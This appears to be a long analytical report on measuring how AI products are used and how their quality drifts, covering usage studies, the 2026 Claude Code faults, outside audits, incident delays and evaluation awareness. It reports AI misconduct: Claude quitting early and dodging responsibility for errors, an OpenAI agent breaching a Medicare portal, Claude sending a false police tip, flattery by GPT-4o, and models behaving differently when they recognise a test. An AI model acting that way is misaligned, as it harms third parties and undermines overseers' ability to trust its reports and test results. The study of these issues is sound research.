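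A privacy guarantee for single conversations gives weaker protection to a person who has had hundreds. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's formal guarantee covers only single conversations and that protection for users is left to future work. If each person may contribute up to 100 conversations a month, protecting people takes 100 times as much noise, which changes a monthly count by about 140 conversations either way. Publishing every month weakens the guarantee further, because the same people appear again. Under the simplest accounting, keeping ε at 1 for a whole year of monthly counts raises the noise in each count to about 1,700 conversations. A large provider could accept that much noise when counting common uses, but it would hide a rare harm.

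### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began as a series of waves, reports how people use Claude, mainly for work. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer fixed questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025, covering how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded. The report published in March used conversations from 5 to 12 February, just as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Any change since November could therefore come from the new model, new users or the time of year.

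The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the February sample contained a million conversations and that people who had used Claude for longer got better results. Practice may have helped them, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving more successful users in the long-standing group. Following the same accounts from the day they opened would help separate these explanations, if researchers also counted the people who left.

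The latest round, published in June 2026, replaced seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling, so Anthropic (2026) can now study use by the hour. Personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a difference that a full week's sample would average out. The American tax deadline, however, could distort a week's sample. On 14 and 15 April, tax questions were about eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample of those two days and five days like an average day in May would have shown about three times the May share of tax questions. Continuous tracking prevents Anthropic, like advertisers, from mistaking an unusual week for a trend.

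However, the conversation is becoming a less stable unit of measurement. In Anthropic's chat and office products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, the median session that produced a blog had one human prompt. If users move from the chat and office products to Claude Code, the average number of exchanges will fall even if nobody changes how they work within either. The June round also changed the sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produced, so comparisons with earlier rounds need care.

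Anthropic also linked survey answers to usage records, the closest AI counterpart to single-source data. It combined the answers of about 9,700 people with up to 20 randomly chosen sessions from each, recorded between mid-May and early June. People who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security. They reported learning as much as other users did, but Anthropic acknowledges that people can lose skills without noticing.

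The sample is far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions, so the results provide little evidence about occasional users. Twenty randomly chosen sessions are also a noisy measure of how someone works. If people hand over a whole task in about half of all sessions, chance would account for roughly a fifth of the observed variation between people, which would make any link with their answers look weaker than it is.

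The survey has had only one round so far, so it cannot show whether delegating work makes people optimistic or whether optimists delegate more. A panel could at least show which came first. Anthropic's privacy terms for a separate interview programme let the company combine answers with summaries of use and analyse repeat participants' answers over time.

### ChatGPT users by the date they joined

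*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), OpenAI's best-known usage study, follows cohorts of users. It draws on about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A model classified one message from each conversation, and no researcher read the text. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%.

New users with different interests could have produced that rise without anyone changing their habits. Chatterji and colleagues checked for this by grouping people by when they signed up, and found that most of the rise had happened within the groups. This comparison is more informative than an overall average, but a group's figures can still change just because some of its members stop using ChatGPT.

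The study covered only consumer accounts, so it missed workers who used ChatGPT through an employer's subscription. If companies bought more subscriptions during the year, some work messages would have moved out of the sample, and the share of personal messages would have risen for that reason alone.

### What the logs leave out

A conversation log usually ends before the outcome that matters. A provider can see that someone asked about chest pain and received sensible advice, but not whether they went to hospital. Nor can it see whether a student who asked for an essay learned anything. Tamkin and colleagues could describe what people requested in a million conversations, but they warned, as cited by Rao and colleagues, that such data do not directly show the full effects on society or establish what a user intended.

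A provider's logs also cover only accounts on its own product. Suppose an employee asks Claude 40 questions a week in March, and in June asks Claude 20 and ChatGPT 20. Anthropic's records show use falling by half, and OpenAI's show a new user, although the employee relies on AI as much as before. A scanner panel avoids this problem because it follows a household across every brand it buys.

Some use leaves no record with any provider, because people can download open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published, and run them on their own computers. Workshop participants also told Rao and colleagues that employers often do not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts and devices.

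Business use is another gap. The Clio study excluded it, and some companies pay for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a system that will detect misuse while keeping the data in cloud storage the customer controls. That protects trade secrets, but a study of Anthropic's own records won't include those customers unless they agree to take part.

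A panel organised around people could fill several of these gaps. Members would agree to let software record their use of every AI product and would share selected outcomes, such as test results or sick leave. But Project Apollo shows how hard it is to keep such a panel funded, and the panel's size would limit what researchers could study. A panel of 11,000 people would include only about 110 cases of a harm that affects 1% of people, and about one case of a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

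### Who runs the meter

Advertisers would not accept a television channel's own count of its audience, because the channel charges them by the viewer. In Britain, broadcasters and the trade body for advertising agencies jointly own Barb, which measures television audiences. Sellers of advertising gain from a high count and buyers from a low one, so each side has a reason to look for errors that favour the other.

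The American system relies more on audits. Nielsen is a private company, but an industry body, the Media Rating Council, has independent accountants examine Nielsen's methods. In 2021 the council suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national television ratings after the company undercounted viewing during the pandemic. Nielsen had to improve its methods before the council restored the accreditation in 2023.

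No comparable body audits the usage figures that AI providers publish. The provider chooses the questions, draws the sample, runs the classifier and decides which results to release. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data and that what they publish often answers their own questions rather than outsiders'.

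Anthropic tried a partial remedy in spring 2026 by letting three institutions design their own studies. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, these were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and the institutions had about 60 days to analyse the results. Anthropic could review how the researchers described the data and methods, and it asked for some corrections, but the researchers drew their own conclusions. Anthropic also published the summaries the researchers had received.

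The researchers were free to choose their questions, but Anthropic collected the data. If its sampling or classification was wrong, all three studies could share the mistake, and researchers probably couldn't detect it from the summaries alone. An auditor could test the classifier on invented conversations with known topics, as Tamkin and colleagues did, but without telling Anthropic the topics. To check the sampling, the auditor would need access to the underlying records.

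### METR inside Anthropic

METR later received much deeper access for a different question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its assessment shows what happens when an outsider studies a company's internal data, though it did not track a released system. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training data on computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

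METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot fully check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and to state its main conclusions about risk freely.

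Anthropic's redaction rights did not prevent METR from disagreeing with it in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic still controlled what METR could examine. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it was slow to contest redactions. The report calls for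 clearer rules on what evaluators and the public should see.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on the company to invite them. An audience auditor is in a stronger position because advertisers expect accreditation, so a measurement company loses something by refusing an audit. The auditor's detailed audits are also confidential, but representatives of buyers and sellers can read them before deciding on accreditation. Only METR and Anthropic saw the redacted evidence.

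### The case against wider access

Companies have real reasons to withhold data. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Usage figures are also sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them which customers to pursue. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

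These objections apply more to publishing raw conversations than to an audit. An auditor could examine the sampling, classification and error rates on the company's computers and publish only a verdict on whether the figures are sound. Delaying publication would make the figures less useful to competitors. Neither arrangement removes the privacy risk, since every additional person with access could misuse it. The attack on Clio shows that summaries can leak private information too.

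Some chatbot data already reach outside companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 17 of 20 tested chatbots contacted such companies during ordinary chats, and that 73 of the 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside web domain were for advertising. Users might reasonably prefer an audited study to this data sharing, but that would not mean they had consented to either.

Mowshowitz instead supports Congress using its legal powers to obtain the full METR report. A legislature can do this without being invited to see the report, but it may lack the expertise to judge the evidence, and its members could leak it.

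### What officials ask for

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems into six categories. The table gives one of the gaps or barriers they report for each, alongside what a provider could learn from its own records:

| Category | What it covers | Gap or barrier | What a provider's records could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable correct answers to check against | Changes in answers, but often not whether they are right |
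| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Logs scattered across many computers | Delays and failures on its own servers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Limited understanding of users' intentions | What people ask for, but not why |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect | Suspicious activity in its own products |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and rules | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service | Breaches in the conversations it keeps |
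| Large-scale impacts | Effects on human flourishing | No settled measures of benefit | Very little about life outside the conversation |

Some problems affect every category. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and little sharing of information between companies. Workshop participants pointed out that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to disclose what makes them look bad. One participant expected pop-up surveys to be biased because mainly unhappy users would answer them.

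The publication describes these problems but does not require anyone to solve them. The European Union's AI Act imposes a narrower duty. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must have a monitoring plan. They must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, including any data that the organisations using it supply, to check that it still complies with the Act.

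The Act's duties for high-risk systems were mostly due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, a general chatbot will usually fall outside Article 72 unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use. The article also does not require providers to publish their monitoring data or give independent researchers access to it. A recruitment company could therefore meet its monitoring duty with records that only it and the authorities see.

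## Complaints, fault reports and incidents

Users can notice a fault without access to a provider's records. Complaints are not a designed sample, but they come from every kind of work people do with a product, including work that no test covers. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples helped it find the three Claude Code faults of spring 2026.

### Why Anthropic's tests did not catch the faults

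Anthropic knew about the first problem before it lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March. Its tests had shown slightly worse results in exchange for much shorter waits on most tasks. The company expected users to accept this trade, but they didn't, and it reversed the change on 7 April. A tracker could have measured the drop in quality more precisely, but it couldn't have shown whether customers would mind.

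The memory fault, which lasted from 26 March to 10 April, affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external versions. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause. When it later gave two of its models the faulty code and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

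The fault had a side effect that might have been easier to track. Claude Code saves money by reusing stored copies of earlier requests, and with the reasoning missing, new requests no longer matched those copies. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A provider can count failed matches in every session but can run only a limited number of coding tests.

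Anthropic tested the length instruction of 16 April for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. The company removed the instruction on 20 April. A large set of evaluations is likely to include a low score by chance, but this drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation.

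Anthropic began investigating in early March, when the complaints still looked like ordinary variation. Suppose a company receives 200 complaints in a normal week and a fault adds 50. If complaints arrived independently, the weekly count would typically vary by about 14, the square root of 200, and 50 more would stand out. But the count also rises with outages, price changes and new users. If it normally varies by 40 for such reasons, an extra 50 is unremarkable. Claude had all three that spring, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Dividing complaints by the number of sessions would have corrected for user growth but not for the outages.

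Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to test every change to its system prompt on each model, and to release risky changes gradually. Using the public version might not have exposed the memory fault, because the display change hid it so well. Gradual release will help most if the company measures results in the kind of session the change affects.

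### One programmer's 6,852 session files

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The analysis behind the complaint covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (VentureBeat, 2026).

The files appear to belong to Ben Vanik, although press reports treated the analysis as Laurenzo's. benvanik (2026) posted the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note calling the data the poster's own. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's history of the episode, also credits the data analysis to Vanik. The data are best read as one user's diary, although the program recorded them automatically, so they do not depend on anyone's memory.

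The diary records how Claude worked, which a pass rate does not show. The table lists the number of files Claude read per edit alongside the changes to the product.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | The model starts deciding how long to reason |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
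| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Memory fault begins |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before 4 March, so the faults described in Anthropic's April account cannot explain it. The change of 9 February is a possible cause. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, examined another user's sessions and found that Claude had done no reasoning on some turns where it invented facts. However, the account does not list this as a cause. The steepest fall came even earlier, but the first week contains only three days of logs.

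The user's work also changed. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, by early March. Recorded requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Claude may read fewer files per edit on some projects than on others, so the ratio could have fallen even if the program had stayed the same. Judging from the percentages, the baseline also covers only about 1,200 edits between 30 January and 12 February, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Claude had deleted the January logs that could have extended it.

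One of the most quoted figures is particularly weak. Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from quitting early or avoiding responsibility for errors. It was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote it in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script was not yet running. Claude wrote the report, and apparently nobody checked the sums. The listed categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, rather than 173.

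The logs are good evidence that Claude Code worked differently for this user in March than in early February, but they do not show why. *Thinking Depth Regression* withdrew some of its explanations after Anthropic published its account, but stood by the measurements. If 50 programmers doing different kinds of work had kept the same record, and most of their logs had shown a fall at the same time, that would have been much stronger evidence that the product was the cause.

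### What the public tracker showed

MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code, which had flagged a decline in January, showed nothing unusual. On 6 April, StanAngeloff's *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* noted that the test's status was "Nominal". *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) described the same reading the next day. By 6 April, the lower default had been in force for 33 days and the memory fault had been present for 11.

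The tracker could easily have missed all three faults. Opus 4.6 had been available for only about four weeks before 4 March, so the tracker could have run roughly 1,400 tasks before the change and 1,700 during it. With a pass rate near 55%, the minimum detectable change between two such samples is about 5 points, or somewhat less if both samples use the same tasks. Anthropic's tests had found only a slight decline.

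Running more tasks would not have revealed the memory fault, because a benchmark task normally runs from start to finish without the hour-long break that triggered it. The length instruction lasted four days, and the 200 tasks the tracker ran in that time were far too few to reveal a 3-point drop. The instruction also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, when the tracker needed a new baseline anyway.

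Brown charted pass rates on the same benchmark and gives baselines of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7, but mentions no fall in the spring. The chart covers about 95 days up to June, so it probably began around the time Anthropic lowered the default effort. In that case, the 54% was measured with the fault already present, and the chart would not show a fall. Brown credits the 11-point rise to the new model, but Anthropic also gave Opus 4.7 a higher default effort than Opus 4.6 had ever had, which may explain part of the rise.

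### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that had followed a similar course the year before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose worse responses more often than it should have.

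The routing fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that roughly 30% of Claude Code users were affected during the episode. A fault can reach many users while affecting few requests. If each request has a 1% chance of failing, someone who sends 50 has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure.

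Complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation. Anthropic started investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its internal evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and could still complete the task.

The repairs also reached customers at different times. FAUN.dev reports that the main routing fix came on 4 September and was complete on Google's cloud service on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September. During those two weeks, customers using what they thought was the same model could get different results depending on which company provided it. A tracker should therefore record the provider as well as the model's name. Testing through the API could have revealed the 2025 faults, because they were in the systems that ran the models, but not the 2026 faults, which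 were in the product layer.

### When a fault affects one session in 20

Suppose a fault lowers the success rate by 20 points, but only in 5% of sessions. The average falls by 0.05 × 20, or 1 point. With a success rate p near 55%, the number of separate runs needed in each period to detect a drop of d is

n = 2p(1 − p) × 2.8² / d²

With d at 0.01, this gives about 39,000 runs. At 50 runs a day, a tracker would need more than two years before the fault and another two years after it.

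If researchers test only the affected kind of session, d is 0.20 and n is about 97. A tracker could test that many in two days for each period. The requirement falls by a factor of 400 because the drop is 20 times larger and the formula squares it. If researchers have to wait for such sessions to occur in ordinary use, they need about 1,940 sessions to find 97, which is a twentieth of the original number.

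Researchers rarely know in advance which group to test. They could divide sessions into 20 types, such as long ones, resumed ones and ones in particular programming languages, and check each. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, they would need a stricter threshold for each type, which raises the number of runs per type from 97 to about 185 in each period. Twenty types would then require 3,700 runs per period, far fewer than 39,000. This works only if one of the types matches the sessions the fault affects.

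A provider can choose which types to test better than an outsider can because it knows what it has just changed. For example, after an update that clears reasoning from idle sessions, it should test a session that sits idle for more than an hour and then continues. Complaints can also suggest types to test if users describe what they were doing.

A case the provider considers rare may be routine for some customers. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that the programmer Simon Willison had 11 sessions open while reading Anthropic's account and did much of his work in old ones. If 5% of users get the fault in every session, those users see a serious decline that is hard to detect in the average. They are also more likely to notice it than someone who encounters it once a month.

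### When no failure appears in the sample

Some faults are so rare that a tracker may never meet one. If a failure has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Prolific's detector wrongly flagged none of 124 human surveys, so the upper limit on its false alarm rate is 3/124, or about 2.4%.

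| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 (one day of a tracker like MarginLab's) | 6% |
| 1,500 (30 days) | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 18,250 (one year) | 0.016%, or 1 in 6,100 |
| 3,000,000 (164 years) | 1 in a million |

If people start a million sessions a day with a product, a failure rate of 1 in 6,100 means about 160 failures a day. A year of runs without a failure would not rule out that rate. Three million runs would cost $6 million to $9 million at the API prices that MarginLab's developer quoted.

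The rule gives too low a limit when trials resemble each other. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit recorded no non-responses in 300 answers, which would put the upper limit on the non-response rate at 1% if the answers were independent. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 answers would carry as much information as about 44 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 7%. The same caution applies to a year of runs on the same 50 tasks.

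Trackers therefore suit faults common enough to appear in their samples. For rare and severe failures, researchers can try to provoke the failure or search the provider's records for it. They can also track a more common warning sign. Suppose an agent tries to get round a restriction in one session in 1,000, and one attempt in 1,000 causes serious harm. A tracker with 50 runs a day would record about 18 attempts a year but almost certainly no serious harm. A rise in attempts would be a useful warning, though researchers could not assume that the proportion causing harm had stayed the same.

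### Who notices and who speaks

The number of complaints about a fault depends on how many users it affects, how many of them notice and how many of those complain. Suppose a fault affects 5,000 of 100,000 users, half of them notice, and 2% of those complain, which makes 50 complaints. If a widely shared post raises that 2% to 6%, there are 150 complaints. If one in 1,000 of the unaffected users also complains, after mistaking an ordinary error for the fault, that adds another 95. The total has then risen from 50 to 245, although the fault still affects the same 5,000 users.

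Publicity can lag behind faults, as it did in April 2026. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April. VentureBeat reports that screenshots of Laurenzo's complaint spread widely on X on 11 April, and that the testing group BridgeMind announced the next day that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The earlier test had used 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the 6 tasks common to both tests, an outside researcher calculated a fall of only about 2 points, from 87.6% to 85.4%.

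Some users may still have had a real fault that week. VentureBeat's list of customers who got the higher default back on 7 April includes business customers and people who paid through the API, but not individual subscribers. Anthropic's account does not distinguish between these groups. To compare complaints with faults, researchers need to know when each group received each repair.

Providers can also dismiss valid complaints too quickly. Cherny first pointed to the effort setting, which users could raise themselves. But *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Microsoft researcher who had set it to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy and repetitive. The memory fault could plausibly explain this, because a higher setting would not have protected users from it. Other programmers on Hacker News saw no change and suspected that the novelty of a new model had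 worn off. Both they and the users who complained could have been right about their own sessions.

People complain only about problems they notice. Nolan quotes the head of a cybersecurity firm who warned that novice programmers would not catch the flaws in Claude's code. That firm tracked defects, security issues and how many tasks Claude completed, and reported a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan does not explain how the firm combined these measures into one figure. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Nolan cites this as a sign of the decline, but similar figures for two different models are not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March. Users may even welcome a harmful change, as many did when GPT-4o flattered them.

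A provider could reduce these biases by asking a random sample of users about a session they have just finished. Some would not reply, but publicity should affect the results less than it affects the number of people who complain. Complaints would still be better for finding unexpected problems, especially if the feedback form automatically attached the system's version and settings and, with permission, the session itself.

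### How long incidents took to surface

Complaints work least well when the person harmed is not a user. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to ask where it came from. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

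| Event | Began | Full public account, or notice to those affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's infrastructure bugs | Early August 2025 | 17 September 2025 | About 6 weeks |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 50 days |
| Memory fault | 26 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 28 days |
| Length instruction | 16 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 7 days |
| Medicare breach | June 2026 | September 2026 | About 3 months |
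| False police tip | July 2026 | September 2026 | About 2 months |

These delays combine the time a company took to notice a problem, understand it and tell people. For example, Anthropic told users about the lower default when it introduced it, but took seven weeks to publish an account of the damage. The cases are also not a random sample, and the table cannot include incidents that nobody has discovered, so the typical delay may be longer.

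A coding tracker would probably have missed both the breach and the false tip even if they had happened during one of its runs, because it scores only whether the agent completes the task. To find such incidents sooner, providers would have to search their records for what agents did while working, such as sending data to a website the task did not require.

Companies have a reason to investigate before they publish an explanation, since early ones can be wrong, but they can tell people that something has happened before they know why. In September 2025 Anthropic opened a public incident on its status page before it had identified every cause (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). A similar early notice to the Australian government or the Philadelphia police would have let them check their own systems while the company was still investigating.

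## Does being measured change the answers?

Unlike users who complain about a fault on their own initiative, the people and models in a tracker answer because a researcher asked them. Asking can change what the researcher wants to measure.

### What an interview does to people

*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) found that asking households whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it later. *The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) found that car owners were more likely to buy their current brand again if researchers had asked about their intentions. Most trackers ask about purchase intention, so a panel could make its members more loyal to their current brands than the public is, and understate how many customers a new brand was winning.

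Researchers disagree about how much conditioning matters in long-running panels. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) concluded that conditioning adds no significant error to estimates from Pew's own panel. *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2024) compared panel members with different amounts of survey experience, and noted that earlier research gave no clear picture of when conditioning occurs or how it works. *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (2024), a study of an Australian panel, suggests that the risk may be greatest when members answer the same questions in every wave, as they do in a tracker.

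Researchers can check for conditioning by putting the same questions to a control sample of people who have never taken part. This check needs large samples to detect small effects. With answers near 40%, detecting a 3-point effect would take about 4,200 people in each group. Dropout could also account for some of any difference between the groups.

Rotation keeps the effect of earlier interviews from distorting the trend, as long as that effect stays the same. Suppose 40% of people say in their first interview that they check a chatbot's advice, and 44% say so in every later one, because the first interview made them think about it. A panel that never replaced anyone would show a 4-point rise between its first two waves, although nothing had changed outside the panel. If each member instead serves for four waves and a quarter of the panel is always new, every wave shows 43%, which is 3 points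 too high but correctly shows no change over time.

Limiting how long members stay on a panel also keeps them from becoming practised survey-takers, who may rush through familiar questions. But if a member leaves after four quarterly surveys, researchers can't tell whether three years of using AI weakened a skill.

### A respondent that forgets

Answering a survey can change how people answer later ones, a problem survey researchers have never solved. A model with no memory between sessions doesn't have this problem, because answering a question does not change its weights. A tracker can ask it the same question every morning for a year without affecting later answers, provided that each question gets a new conversation.

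Products that remember their users are an exception. A long-running test account that asked about self-harm every Monday might start getting more careful answers than an ordinary user would. To measure this, researchers could set up pairs of accounts with the same invented history, then ask one account the tracker's questions in every wave and the other only in the final wave. The second account serves as a fresh control. This method works better with accounts than with people because the two accounts in a pair start out identical and neither can drop out.

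Questions can also reach a model through its training data. If a tracker publishes its questions and answers, the next version of the model may have learned them and will then score higher without being more capable. Questions that researchers type into a consumer account may also end up in the provider's training data if the account's settings allow it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the questions might have leaked, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Memory therefore cannot explain all of Astra's skill,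 but the new test does not show how much leaked answers contributed to the perfect score.

Recent test questions are useful only until the next model trains on them, but unpublished ones last longer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which asks a model to estimate the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so no model could have read the answers online. However, relying on unpublished results keeps tests small. If a model predicted half of 21 independent results correctly, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, and results from the same laboratory may not be independent.

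A tracker can measure leakage by publishing a random half of its questions and withholding the rest. If the score rises from 60% to 75% on the published half but only from 60% to 66% on the private half, about 9 points of the 15-point rise probably come from leaked answers. The provider can still see the private half, because researchers have to send the questions to its servers to get answers.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

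A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness that a model states in its written reasoning from awareness that researchers can find only in its internal activity. Whoever runs a tracker also needs to know whether the model then behaves differently, because only a change in behaviour can bias the results.

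A model's remarks about being tested are the easiest sign of test awareness to count. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe but called the finding an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

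Counting how often models say they are being tested can miss most of their awareness of it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this awareness inside six open-weight models. They recorded how each model's internal activity differed between prompts that said it was talking to a real user and prompts that said it was talking to an evaluator. They then checked whether the same difference separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty test. In every model, the signal from the best layer could tell a random chat message from a random test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal also poorly predicted which questions would prompt a model to remark on being tested, and in most of the models it did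 no better than a signal chosen at random.

The internal signal may reflect the format of the question rather than awareness of being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such measures respond overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. This could explain part of Heidari and colleagues' result, because they compared casual chat with benchmark questions. A model that behaves differently whenever a question looks like an exam will still give a tracker misleading results, whether or not it has any notion of a test.

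Telling a model that it is not being tested doesn't help much. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were serving real users still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Two studies cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found little effect. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they didn't, and found a gap of more than 1% in only five. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

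In the experiment on drifting models, Kaplan checked whether being tested changed the answers. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. But across the 30 question stems on self-interest, those that looked most like a test showed no more drift than the others. Remarks about testing weren't associated with changes in behaviour either. The unmodified Qwen mentioned being tested in its answers to 11% to 15% of questions. That rose to 75% when Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, yet its answers on self-interest hardly changed.

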